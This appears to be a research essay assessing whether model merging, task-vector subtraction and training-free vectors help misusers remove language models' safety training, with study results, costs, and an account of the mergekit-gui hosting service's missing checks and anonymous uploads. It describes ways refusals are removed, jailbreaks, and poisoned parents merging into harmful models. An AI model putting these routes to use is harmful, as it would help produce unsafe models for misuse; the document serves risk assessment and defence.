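$$\theta_{\text{specialist}} - \tau_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{unsafe}} + \tau_{\text{skill}}$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary merge that adds the specialist's skill to an unsafe model. At full strength, subtracting a safety vector of this kind is therefore the same operation as merging with an unsafe parent. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results are for adding the vector, and they do not establish how well a specialist would work after subtracting it.

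A person without an unsafe model might instead use the difference between an aligned model and its base, since developers often publish both. Bhardwaj and colleagues rejected this difference as a safety vector because the usual alignment methods train a model to be both helpful and harmless, so the difference contains both. Chen and colleagues call it the "instruction vector" and use it to represent instruction-following. Subtracting all of it from the aligned model gives back the base model, which makes a poor assistant. Subtracting part of it interpolates towards the base, which reduced safety scores on a toxicity test in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025).

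Researchers disagree about how far safety can be separated from usefulness. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion weights. They took the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training were more effective along these directions than along random ones, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. In another experiment, they trained on a mixture of harmful and useful examples and then removed the supposed safety directions from the change. This made the model less harmful but also worse at maths.

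They conclude that safety is highly entangled with general learning. If so, subtracting the difference between the aligned and base weights should reduce the model's ability considerably. But this conclusion looks too broad given a result from Ma and colleagues. They estimated a safety direction by comparing Qwen with an uncensored version of it, then removed that direction from the original model. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 20% to 64%, while scores on maths and general knowledge each fell by only about one point.

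The two studies' results may differ because they compared different pairs of models. An aligned model and its base differ in almost everything that alignment taught, whereas an aligned model and an uncensored copy of it may differ in little except refusals. That would also explain why Bhardwaj and colleagues needed an unsafe counterpart. Getting a clean vector seems to require a comparison with a model that has already lost its safety training, so the person would still have to find or make one before subtracting.

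A model can lose its refusals along more than one direction. Ma and colleagues built a defence that removes any part of a parent's task vector lying along their estimated safety direction. It worked almost perfectly on an uncensored parent made by the same method as the one used to estimate that direction, reducing compliance in the Qwen merge from 46% to 18%. But when the uncensored parent came from fine-tuning, almost none of its task vector lay along that direction, and compliance fell only from 47% to 45%. A merging service that screened parents by this measure would miss those uncensored by fine-tuning.

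### Task vectors without training

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (September 2026), Perin, Boscaini and colleagues removed the need for a second model. They ran a model on prompts that brought out a trait and on prompts that suppressed it, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity. They then calculated a change to the weights that would push the model's activity in the direction of that difference. People can add or subtract this change like any other task vector.

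This method is closer to direct editing than to weight composition. It also takes computation, since Perin and colleagues had to generate many answers, filter them with another language model, and test different settings to find a good one. But it is relevant to composition because it produces a task vector without training.

The experiments tested three traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: "evil", hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model rated how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100.

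| Trait and model | Before | Training-free vector added | Vector from fine-tuning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, Llama | 0.0 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Evil, Qwen | 0.0 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 17.0 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 11.5 | 99.8 | 74.0 |
| Sycophancy, Llama | 3.6 | 94.6 | 89.6 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen | 4.4 | 89.8 | 60.1 |

The training-free vectors worked at least as well as ordinary task vectors for hallucination and sycophancy, but were weaker for evil, the most obviously harmful of the three traits. The training-free evil vector did less damage to other abilities, though. It lowered Llama's score on a maths test from 77.1% to 76.4%, while the evil vector from fine-tuning lowered it to 60.0%.

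Subtracting a trait's vector also suppressed the trait when Perin and colleagues told the models to show it. Under these instructions, subtraction lowered Llama's evil score from 95.4 to 0.5. Subtracting all three vectors at once suppressed all three traits. Llama lost almost no general knowledge or maths ability, but Qwen's maths score fell from 78.5% in the unedited model to 69.6%.

On the same test, instructions alone brought the unmodified Llama to an evil score of 95.4, well above the 63.3 that the training-free vector produced without instructions. The vector's effect is permanent, though, and needs no special prompt, which could matter to someone distributing a model. On a separate test of moral judgement, adding the vector lowered Llama's accuracy only from 50.1% to 45.7%.

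More importantly, an evil tone is different from a willingness to help with harmful tasks. Perin and colleagues scored the traits but did not measure whether the edited models complied with harmful requests. They warn that people could misuse the method to amplify traits, and that even harmless edits may weaken safety. The study shows that people can strengthen some unwanted traits without a fine-tuned parent, but not that they can remove refusals this way, as existing direct editing methods already can.

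### Quality and control

Most of the quality figures so far are benchmark averages, which can hide serious faults. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied merging models to suit different human preferences, using sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion weights and three popular merging methods. They found that a merged model's output can degenerate in places even when its overall performance seems to improve. Text degeneration usually means that a model falls into repetition or incoherence. They found this problem both when they interpolated between models and when they extrapolated beyond them.

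A multiple-choice test would easily miss such a fault, because each answer is only one letter. The fault could matter a great deal to someone who wants long, accurate instructions, because one garbled passage may make the whole answer useless. Qing and colleagues were not trying to build harmful models, so we can't tell from their work how often the problem would affect an uncensored merge. But their work is a reason to doubt that a merge with good benchmark scores is as usable as its parents. The same doubt applies to harmful fine-tunes such as Volkov's.

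Merging also works less reliably when the models aren't a carefully chosen pair. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit et al., 2026) found that most of the more elaborate merging methods brought no notable improvement over the base model when the parent models were a mixed and possibly conflicting collection. Someone combining whatever is available on Hugging Face therefore can't count on matching Hammoud and colleagues' merges, which outperformed both parent models in biology.

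Fine-tuning gives more direct control over the result than merging does. If a fine-tuned model still refuses one kind of request, the person training it can add examples of that kind and train again. Someone who merges can choose only the parents, the method and the strength of each contribution. They also get everything else in a parent's task vector, and they cannot add knowledge that none of the parents has.

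Composition lets a person change the strength of a behaviour without retraining. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024), interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned models changed politeness, formality and simplicity roughly in proportion, and the text stayed fluent. Ma and colleagues saw a similarly steady rise in compliance as they increased the uncensored parent's share. In the 2024 experiments, the changes stayed smooth only a short way beyond the two models, after which the results became unpredictable. Subtraction often goes beyond the starting models, so it is the form of composition most exposed to this unpredictability.

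None of these studies directly compares harmful fine-tuning with a merge or subtraction that has the same aim. A fair comparison would start from one aligned model, use both methods for the same target, and measure compliance, the quality of the harmful answers, the loss of other abilities, and the total effort, including the effort of finding suitable parent models. Perin and colleagues' method is the closest to this. They compared training-free vectors with vectors from fine-tuning on the same models, but they measured traits instead of refusals. Lin and colleagues did measure refusals in samples of published models, and the fine-tuned models complied more often than the merged ones. But those models had different starting points and makers, so the gap may have little to do with the two methods. Neither study tested whether the harmful answers were correct enough to be useful.

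## If the parent models are public, can a merge add any risk?

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (October 2025), Hu, Minixhofer and Collier make the clearest argument that a merge adds no risk when the base model is already public. They call the base the "Safety Floor" and hold that any merge of it with its aligned version is at least as safe as the base alone. By contrast, Jang, Kim and colleagues warn in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) of a "governance gap" in which people recombine released weights into mixtures that bypass safety alignment or licence terms.

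Hu and colleagues wanted to repair the overconfidence that alignment causes, not to study misuse. On hard science questions, alignment raised the average confidence of Google's Gemma 3 models from about 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy. Mixing the aligned model with its base undid part of this. A half-and-half merge of the 12-billion-weight Gemma answered 44.1% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, against 42.4% for the base and 39.8% for the aligned model. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was half that of the aligned model. Because such a merge puts weights without safety training back into a model that had it, they also checked whether merging affected safety.

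### Three premises

Their argument needs three things to be true:

1. The base model is already available to anyone who could make the merge.
2. Every merge of the base and aligned models is at least as safe as the base.
3. A model that is no less safe than a public one adds no risk.

The first is true almost by definition, because nobody can mix in base weights they don't have. An outsider who can make the merge can therefore also run the base. The exception would be if a developer kept the base private and published a merge containing part of it.

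A guarantee that a merged model is no worse than the base would be worth much more for some model families than for others, because some base models refuse far more harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that on 200 harmful requests, a Qwen base model refused 97.5%, a Llama one 47.5% and a Ministral one 29.5%. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 48% for the base models it tested. Some of these refusals may come from developers filtering the pretraining data or including examples of refusals in it.

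### Is a merge at least as safe as its parents?

The arithmetic of merging does not guarantee the second premise, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. A model whose weights lie between those of two others can therefore behave in ways that neither of them does. Hu and colleagues tested the premise on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, with nine merges of each. They used ToxiGen, which they treat as a measure of toxicity (higher is safer), and WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge (lower is safer).

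| Share of aligned weights | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (aligned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges showed more hazardous knowledge than either parent. Hu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that no merge is less safe than the base, but their results fully support this only for Gemma on ToxiGen.

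The gaps are small, at most 2.5 points on ToxiGen and 2.4 points above the higher parent on WMDP. The table gives no margins of error, so they may be noise. The agreement among the nine merges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the merges are closely related and were all tested on the same questions.

Still, the WMDP result has a plausible cause. The study's main finding is that merges can show more knowledge than either parent. The best merge beat the better parent on MMLU-Pro by 1.9 points for Gemma 12B and 2.5 points for Gemma 27B, and Qwen's scores on MMLU-Pro and WMDP peaked at the same mixture. A method that recovers knowledge in general would probably recover some hazardous knowledge too. Even if the effect is real, a 2.4-point gain is about one more correct answer per forty questions, and choosing a correct answer is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous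 task.

Merges of other kinds of parents also mostly support the premise. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), the ten pairwise merges of five specialised models complied with almost none of the harmful requests put to them directly. Ma and colleagues' full results for their 120 merges are more informative, because half had an uncensored parent. None exceeded its more compliant parent's compliance rate by more than about two percentage points. In a separate test, they merged Qwen with an uncensored model that complied with 68% of requests, and the merge complied with 62%.

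Testing a merged model only with direct requests can miss a weakness, though the merge didn't necessarily create it. Ma and colleagues merged Gemma 2 9B with a model specialised in maths, and the merged model complied with only 2% of plainly worded harmful requests. When they reworded the requests using well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), the merged model complied with 60% and the unmerged Gemma with 64%.

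There are two clear exceptions. Some of Hammoud and colleagues' automatically tuned merges were much less safe than any of their parents. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports harmful response rates of up to 85.4% in merges of parents that were each safe alone but had hidden components planted in them. The second result disproves any general rule that a merge is no worse than its parents. But it adds less to the risk from someone who just wants a harmful model, because anyone able to prepare such parents could presumably fine-tune one directly.

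### Safety and usefulness together

The third premise is the weakest because it equates risk with safety scores. A model that refuses nothing but cannot follow instructions is of limited use to someone planning harm. The Gemma merge with 90% aligned weights shows why capability also matters. In the table below, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as writing at least 400 words, and the last column gives accuracy on the hardest problems in a competition mathematics dataset.

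| Gemma 3 12B | ToxiGen | IFEval | Hard maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.2 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| Merge, 90% aligned | 58.2 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| Aligned | 86.4 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

The merge keeps 98% of what alignment added to instruction-following, but only 35% of what it added to the ToxiGen score. It is safer than the base, as the floor argument requires, and about four times as good at following instructions. Someone choosing between the two public parents has to give up either usefulness or most of the base's laxness, a trade-off the merge largely avoids.

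Hu and colleagues do not name the merging method behind their safety scores. Their main results, and the IFEval and maths figures above, use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The columns may therefore come from slightly different merges, but this makes little difference here, because at the same proportions ordinary interpolation gave 75.1% on IFEval and a third method gave 73.8%.

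A more important limitation is that the result may be specific to Gemma. A Qwen merge with 90% aligned weights scored 56.8% on IFEval, well below the aligned model's 71.4%, and a Llama 3.1 8B merge scored 39.2% against 73.0%. IFEval scores can also be erratic. At 80% aligned weights, Qwen merges made by ordinary and spherical interpolation scored 36.4% and 58.0% respectively on IFEval, though they were within about two points of each other on every other benchmark. Gemma's scores vary less across merging methods.

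ToxiGen is a larger problem for the example, because it was built for detecting hate speech and does not measure compliance with harmful requests. Gemma's score is exactly 43.2 for the base and the first three merges, which would be a strange coincidence if the four models were writing freely. It would make sense if the test were yes-or-no and all four gave the same answer to every question. In that case, the low scores would partly reflect a failure to do the task, and the drop from 86.4 to 58.2 might have little to do with refusals.

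The closest measurement of refusals suggests that they could survive such a merge. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpolated between the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and tested the models along the way with 80 harmful requests. Merges close to the aligned model were as safe as the aligned model itself. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, which is a crude test, but it does measure refusals. Nobody has yet compared the two results by measuring refusals in Gemma merges.

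Other experiments show that safety and usefulness can change separately. When Peng and colleagues moved four aligned models' weights in random directions, safety held at first and then collapsed abruptly, whereas ability declined gradually. The models still wrote fluently after safety collapsed. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that moving a weaker safety-tuned model's weights towards those of a stronger one gradually reduced the success of jailbreaks without changing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Neither experiment mixed an aligned model with its base, so they make the Gemma pattern more plausible but don't confirm it.

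The base may also be more useful than its IFEval score suggests. Hu and colleagues tested the models without worked examples, which a base model often needs to respond as the user wants. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (2024) compares harmful fine-tuning with putting a few sample answers in a base model's prompt. Someone willing to write such prompts gains less from the merge than the increase from 19.4% to 76.2% suggests.

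### Why the conclusion may survive

The floor argument can fail as a proof and still reach roughly the right conclusion, because the base is not the only public alternative. Let $h(m)$ be how readily a model $m$ complies with harmful requests, and $u(m)$ how useful its answers are. A merge $m$ offers a harmful user something new only if no model $x$ that they could already get satisfies both

$$h(x) \ge h(m) \quad \text{and} \quad u(x) \ge u(m)$$

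If the two parents were the only alternatives, the Gemma merge would probably pass this test, assuming its ToxiGen score is some guide to compliance, because the base model is less useful than the merge and the aligned model is less compliant. But harmful fine-tuning is already cheap and starts from the aligned model, with all its usefulness, and many uncensored models are free to download. An uncensored Gemma that kept most of its ability would match or beat the merge in both usefulness and compliance, so the merge would add no risk.

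*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) tests the existing methods on six models and 323 harmful requests. Direct editing cut the refusal rate of ordinary instruction-following models by 74.4%, and fine-tuning cut it by 62.3%. The cuts were smaller for reasoning models, at 29.3% for direct editing and 45.3% for fine-tuning, but those models had refused less to begin with.

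This reply is stronger than the original argument. It depends on fine-tuning being cheap and effective, whereas the original depends on the base model being public. But the reply is untested in this exact case, because Hu and colleagues did not put an uncensored Gemma through the same tests as their merges.

A person might instead try to surpass the parent models by applying a task vector at more than full strength. Hu and colleagues tried this with the vector that turns the Gemma base model into the aligned model. At 1.1 times full strength, the model still scored 75.4% on IFEval. At 1.5 times it scored 58.8%, and at twice full strength it scored 10.3%, below the base model's score. Accuracy on the hard maths problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6% over the same range.

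Their experiment strengthened alignment rather than weakening it, but it suggests that composition can move a model only a little beyond its starting points before the model stops working. They did not test the opposite direction, past the base model and away from alignment, and anyone trying that would start from a model that already follows instructions badly. Ma and colleagues also did not test an uncensored parent's task vector above full strength. Doing so to make a model more compliant than its uncensored parent might well produce one that complies but writes nonsense.

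### An uncensored parent and a specialist

Merging an uncensored model with a specialist is a more plausible way to make a model more harmful than either parent, because it could combine one parent's compliance with harmful requests and the other's skill. There is little direct evidence of this. Chen and colleagues merged an unsafe model with maths and coding specialists and kept most of both skills, but neither skill is especially dangerous at that level. Ma and colleagues merged their uncensored models only with general-purpose aligned ones.

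Ma and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the two traits could combine without interfering with each other. They trained or collected specialist models in maths, code, medicine, finance and law, and measured how much of each task vector lay along the safety direction they had estimated for Qwen. The share was about 0.1% for every specialist, compared with 99% for an uncensored model made by the same method as the one used to define the direction. Specialist skill and that kind of refusal removal therefore change the weights in almost unrelated ways, so adding one need not undo the other.

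Merging can still damage a model's abilities when the task vectors point in unrelated directions. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of the small model Gemma 3 1B, one trained to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm and the other to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. Yet across four merging methods, grading accuracy fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%, which is worse than guessing, while the refusal rate fell only from 88.0% to between 81% and 85%.

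Choudhary and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of the refusal vector, which was four to five times larger in each layer than the grading vector. The refusal training used about 262,000 examples and the grading training used 9,000. When they cut the refusal training to 9,000 examples, grading still failed under three of the methods. Under the fourth, it recovered only to 20.0%, and the refusal rate dropped to 29.2%. This is one pair of very small models, and in this case the refusals survived. But the same mechanism could erase a specialist's knowledge when the uncensored parent's vector is much larger, or leave refusals in place when it is smaller. Someone merging the two can't assume that the result will combine the specialist's knowledge with the uncensored parent's lack of refusals.

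Instead of merging, a person could take the public specialist and remove its refusals directly, which costs little and doesn't dilute its skill. Some specialists, such as Hammoud and colleagues' biomedical model, have few refusals to remove. A merge would add risk only if it were more capable than the specialist without its refusals and about as compliant. This is possible, since Hammoud and colleagues' biomedical merges outperformed both parents in biology, though those merges used an aligned Llama. None of these studies repeated the experiment with an uncensored Llama, or checked whether merges that answer biology questions better also answer harmful ones better.

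Publishers of specialists may eventually be able to make this kind of merge harder. Jang and colleagues train a model's task vector to work at its intended strength and fail at other strengths, because merging often changes the strength. On eight image-recognition tasks, their protected models were as accurate on their own as unprotected ones (both averaged 88.1% in the smallest system), but they lost accuracy when merged. The tests used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a language model. The method is also designed to resist changes of strength, not further training, so someone could still try to fine-tune the protected specialist.

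## Who gains from a method that needs no compute, and do hosted merge services matter?

A merge skips training, but it still takes computing power, and for a large model it costs about as much as harmful fine-tuning. Spheron's *Model Merging on GPU Cloud* (2026) prices a merge of a 70-billion-weight model at under $2, for 45 minutes on one rented graphics processor. Volkov's harmful fine-tuning of a model that size in 2024 took the same time and had a similar price. Spheron rents out processors, so its figure is partly advertising, and rental prices may have changed since 2024. But any difference in cost is probably too small to affect who can make a harmful model.

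Merging has a clearer advantage on weak hardware. Arcee AI's *mergekit* is a free toolkit that does not need to hold whole models in memory, so it runs on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with as little as 8 GB of memory. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues credit it with thousands of merges. Disk space is the main constraint. KDnuggets' *Merging Language Models with Unsloth Studio* warns that a merge can temporarily take up two to three times the model's size, which is 280 to 420 GB for a model with 70 billion weights at the usual precision. A person with a large disk and enough time can therefore merge a model at home that they could not train there.

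### Who has no other route

Merging helps only people who want a model that nobody has published and cannot fine-tune one themselves. The group is even smaller because some of these people can edit a model directly instead, and others lack suitable parent models to merge. The table compares merging with the two main alternatives.

| | Download an uncensored model | Fine-tune | Merge on one's own machine | Use a hosted merge service |
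|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | None | Under $0.50 for 8 billion weights, under $2.50 for 70 billion | An ordinary computer with a large disk | The host's |
| Data | None | About a hundred examples or more, some of them public | None, but needs an uncensored parent | None, but needs an uncensored parent |
| Skill | Finding and installing a model | Choosing a tool, preparing data, spotting a bad result | Choosing compatible parents and strengths, spotting a bad result | The same, without installing anything |
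| Time | The download | 5 to 45 minutes, plus preparation | Up to about an hour for a large model on a rented processor, longer on a home computer, plus downloads | A wait in a queue, plus the merge |
| Exposure to checks | The repository's rules | A provider can inspect the data; nobody can at home | The repository's rules for each parent | The host sees the parents and the recipe |

Direct editing would look better than merging on most of these rows, especially for small models.

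Merging does little for people with no computing power, although they seem its most obvious beneficiaries, because they still need a machine to run the finished model. An ordinary merge is the same size as each of its parents, so a computer that can run the merge can also run the uncensored parent. People without such a computer can pay to use someone else's. Hugging Face sells credits that let customers call over 250,000 models on other companies' machines, or run any job on rented graphics processors, which could include fine-tuning. Some model pages, such as the one in somebody-to-love (*Upload README.md with huggingface_hub*), also direct visitors to a website where they can chat with the model with "no setup required". A popular uncensored model is probably easier to find on such services than a new merge.

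People without money can also fine-tune small models on free cloud services. In *Frankenstein 2.0*, the hobbyist Questionmarkboy merged three models and then fine-tuned the result entirely on Kaggle, a website that gives its users free access to processors.

Skill is a more plausible barrier, but merging has become very easy. Users of AIencoder's web tool *Merge Recipe Finder* pick an architecture and the specialties they want, and the tool finds compatible models and writes the recipe. Fine-tuning has become easier too. In March 2026, Unsloth AI released Unsloth Studio, a free program that runs on a home computer and lets people fine-tune models without writing code. It can also merge, but according to KDnuggets this mostly means adding an adapter, the small file of weight changes that fine-tuning produces, to its base model. To combine several whole models, users may still need mergekit.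 Unsloth Studio therefore helps people who want to fine-tune at least as much as those who want to merge.

The people who would still gain from merging are a small and unusual group. One example is someone whose computer has plenty of memory but no graphics card, and who refuses to rent one because they don't want a provider to have their details. They could merge a large model at home and run a compressed copy slowly. Another is someone who can follow a recipe on a website but can't install software, so they would need a hosted merge service.

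### How a hosted merge works

The best-known hosted merge service is mergekit-gui, which Arcee AI set up as a Space, a small web application that runs on Hugging Face's machines. Arcee AI's *MergeKit & Arcee.AI* calls it the easiest way to get started with merging. The user pastes in a recipe, a short text that specifies the parent models, the merging method and how much each parent contributes. They can add an access token, which works like a password, to let the service upload files to their Hugging Face account. The service then downloads the parents, merges them and uploads the result.

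The *mergekit-gui* code checks whether the recipe has a valid format, though one version skips that check for two of the three merging commands. It does not compare the parent models with any list of uncensored models or test the finished merge with any prompts. The version that skips the format check can also save the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base as a small file, a compressed task vector.

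The service's code uses the user's token only to upload the result, so it seems able to fetch only parent models that anyone can download without logging in. Any uncensored parent a user names would then already be available to everyone, and the service would save the user only the work of merging it with another model.

A user does not have to give a token. Without one, the service uses the Space owner's token to upload the merge to a shared page called mergekit-community. The page describes its contents as models the community made with the Space. If the user also leaves the name blank, the code generates one from the merging method and seven random letters.

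mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* fits this pattern exactly. It is a 16.1-gigabyte merge, about the size of a model with 8 billion weights, and its uploader is an account called MergeKitBot. Whoever made it very probably gave neither a token nor a name. The page includes the recipe, so a visitor can see which models went into the merge, but nothing on it identifies the person who requested it.

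Hugging Face may have a record of who uses the Space. In 2025 Arcee AI moved the Space to ZeroGPU, a pool of graphics processors that Hugging Face shares among users for free, with a daily time limit for each. To enforce the limits, Hugging Face has to tell users apart. According to an answer in the forum thread *ZeroGPU quota shows 0s left despite active Pro subscription*, Hugging Face attaches an identity signal to each request and uses the IP address of anyone who has not logged in. It is unclear how long Hugging Face keeps these records, or whether a Space's owner can see them.

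An internet address and a token from an account opened under a false name are both weak evidence of who someone is, so the shared bot account gives a careful person little extra anonymity. It mostly protects careless users, who might otherwise have uploaded the merge from accounts under their own names.

A later version of *mergekit-gui* lets users keep a merge private only if they provide a token. Users who stay anonymous by withholding one have to leave both the model and its recipe public, where other people can download the model and a moderator can find it.

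### Which services still run

The official Space, Arcee AI's *mergekit-gui*, has probably stopped working. It had its own powerful graphics processor in May 2024 but was running on the shared pool a year later. By September 2025 its page displayed a runtime error. Its last known status, from November, was the same error with the message "unable to schedule". But in September *MergeKit Uploader*, a Hugging Face profile for another shared account, listed a community merge that was only 19 minutes old. The Space may have been working on and off, or somebody may have used the account with other software.

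Other people can copy a Space and run it. A copy by Steelskull, in *mergekit-gui*, was running in October 2025. However, a copy should not include Arcee AI's token for the shared page, and without it the code gives an error to anyone who lacks their own credentials. Publishing a merge anonymously through the bot therefore seems to have depended on the official Space.

Hugging Face has also made free copies harder to run. Members complain in the forum thread *Official Community Complaint* that the company withdrew free ordinary processors for Spaces without warning. In July 2026, the charity that started the thread *Gradio SDK now marked as “Paid” when creating a new Space* found that new free accounts could no longer choose Gradio, the software that the merge Space is built on. A free account with a verified email address can still host two Spaces on the shared processors once it is 30 days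 old, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU*.

The time limits on those processors make large merges difficult. People who have not logged in get 2 minutes a day, free accounts get 5, and paying subscribers get 40 and can buy more at $1 per 10 minutes. Spheron's 45 minutes for a 70-billion-weight merge would exceed all three limits, although Spheron used a different processor. A small merge may well fit, because the service downloads the parent models before it starts using its graphics time. But small models are also the easiest to fine-tune, edit or download in uncensored form.

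Arcee AI no longer seems to promote the Space. It announced the Space's launch on the front page of its *mergekit* in 2024, but by March 2026 that page instead recommended FrankensteinAI, a separate hosted platform with a public gallery of merges. It is unclear whether FrankensteinAI still operates. *Meet MergeKit v0.1* (Goddard and Atkins, 2025) announced paid hosting for companies, but the address that Arcee AI's documentation gives for merging leads to a "Page Not Found" message.

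Mergekit has outlasted the services built on it. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists a change to mergekit's code in October 2026. Arcee AI had used a licence meant to stop large competitors from hosting mergekit without Arcee's involvement, but later switched to an ordinary open-source licence (Atkins, 2025, *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots*). Anyone with a suitable server can now offer hosted merging.

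### What a merge host could check

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can read the training data, and a set of undisguised harmful examples makes the customer's purpose fairly obvious. A merge host sees only a few model names and some numbers, and the same recipe could come from a criminal, a novelist or someone testing a merging method. But a few names are much easier to check than thousands of training examples, which a customer can disguise.

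The easiest check is to compare the parent models with a list of known uncensored models before merging. Compiling the list takes some work, but 10a Labs and Lin and colleagues have done similar sorting with classifiers. The check should catch many deliberate cases, because uncensored merges seem mostly to inherit their lack of refusals from their parents. A host could also look for negative strengths in a recipe, which indicate subtraction.

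Such a list would block some models needlessly and miss others that refuse too little. Ma and colleagues tested a supposedly uncensored model that was no more compliant than the original, so blocking it would have no benefit. Hammoud and colleagues' biomedical specialist would not be on the list, despite its weak refusals, because nobody published it as uncensored. A user could also upload a listed model again under a new name. The host could catch exact copies by comparing the files, but to catch altered copies it would need methods that identify a model's parents from its weights.

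To avoid relying on names, the host could test the finished merge by sending it a few hundred harmful requests, as Ma and colleagues did, and counting how many it answers. If this took ten minutes, it would cost $1 at the price Hugging Face charges subscribers for extra time, about twice what Volkov spent removing an 8-billion-weight model's safety training. A paid service could afford that, but it is a lot for a free one. The host would also have to choose a pass mark, and a strict one would reject merges whose users had done nothing unusual, because some popular models, such as Mistral's, comply with many harmful requests before any merging.

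Keeping logs is the least expensive measure. A host could require every user to log in and store each merge recipe with the account name, which would at least give investigators a starting point. But the many people who merge models for ordinary reasons would lose privacy.

Hugging Face's rules already give it room to require such checks. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), an outside archive, quotes a clause that allows the company to moderate more types of content as machine learning advances, which is broad enough to cover merges although it does not name them. Under another quoted clause, clear violations of the policy or the law are subject to immediate action. But in March 2026 the site hosted thousands of models openly labelled as uncensored, so Hugging Face evidently does not treat a model's failure to refuse harmful requests as a violation in itself.

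Hugging Face's enforcement has been patchy even where the rules are clearer. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some, but not all, of the models that Transformer's journalists had sent it links to. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes in *Hugging Face* that a partner company scans uploaded models for malicious code. These scans protect the downloader's computer but don't test whether a model refuses any requests.

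Most hosted tools on Hugging Face seem to have no checks. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to the company in July about sexual deepfakes, citing a study by the watchdog AI Forensics. Its researchers reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found signs of output moderation in 3% and of input moderation in none. They also set up their own Spaces without advertising them for sexual content, and 73% of the requests these received were sexual. Free hosted tools can attract misuse, but an image tool produces the harmful picture directly, while a merge service produces a model that the user still has to run.

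Hugging Face has reportedly said that it is not technically possible to filter prompts and scan outputs across its whole platform. That may be true of thousands of Spaces by different developers, but it is a weak excuse for not screening requests to a merge service, since they all go through one form that the owner controls.

Checks at one host may send people elsewhere. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users organised to save the models and uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. People refused by a merge host have an even easier alternative, because mergekit is free and runs on an ordinary computer.

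### A thousand would-be misusers

An example with invented numbers shows how these barriers combine. Suppose 1,000 people want a language model's help with something harmful. An uncensored model that they can already download is good enough for 900 of them. The other 100 want a model that nobody has published, such as one with a particular specialist skill. Of these, 80 can make it by direct editing or fine-tuning, and 20 cannot. Suitable parents exist for a quarter of those 20, who also manage to merge them and have somewhere to run the result. The number who gain from merging is then

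$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.25 = 5$$

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results, all equally invented.

| Change | People who gain from merging |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Another 1,000 people join, all content with existing downloads | 5 |
| 60 of the 100 can edit or fine-tune, instead of 80 | 10 |
| 200 people want an unpublished model, instead of 100 | 10 |
| Merging works for half of those with no other route, instead of a quarter | 10 |

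The total number of would-be misusers hardly matters if most of them can download what they want. The result depends on the 20 people who have no other route, and nobody has measured how large that group really is. A success rate of a quarter may also be too high for them, because somebody who cannot manage a one-command editing tool will probably also struggle to choose good parent models and to notice when a merged model produces nonsense.

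If two of the five can't merge on their own computers, closing every hosted merge service would stop at most those two. They would also need another service to run the model.

Publishing a merge could raise the number above five, because it might suit others among the 20, who could then download it. But any of the 80 capable people who wanted the same model could have made and published it by another method. Sharing therefore adds risk mainly when a merge combines skills that nobody able to edit or fine-tune a model has bothered to combine.

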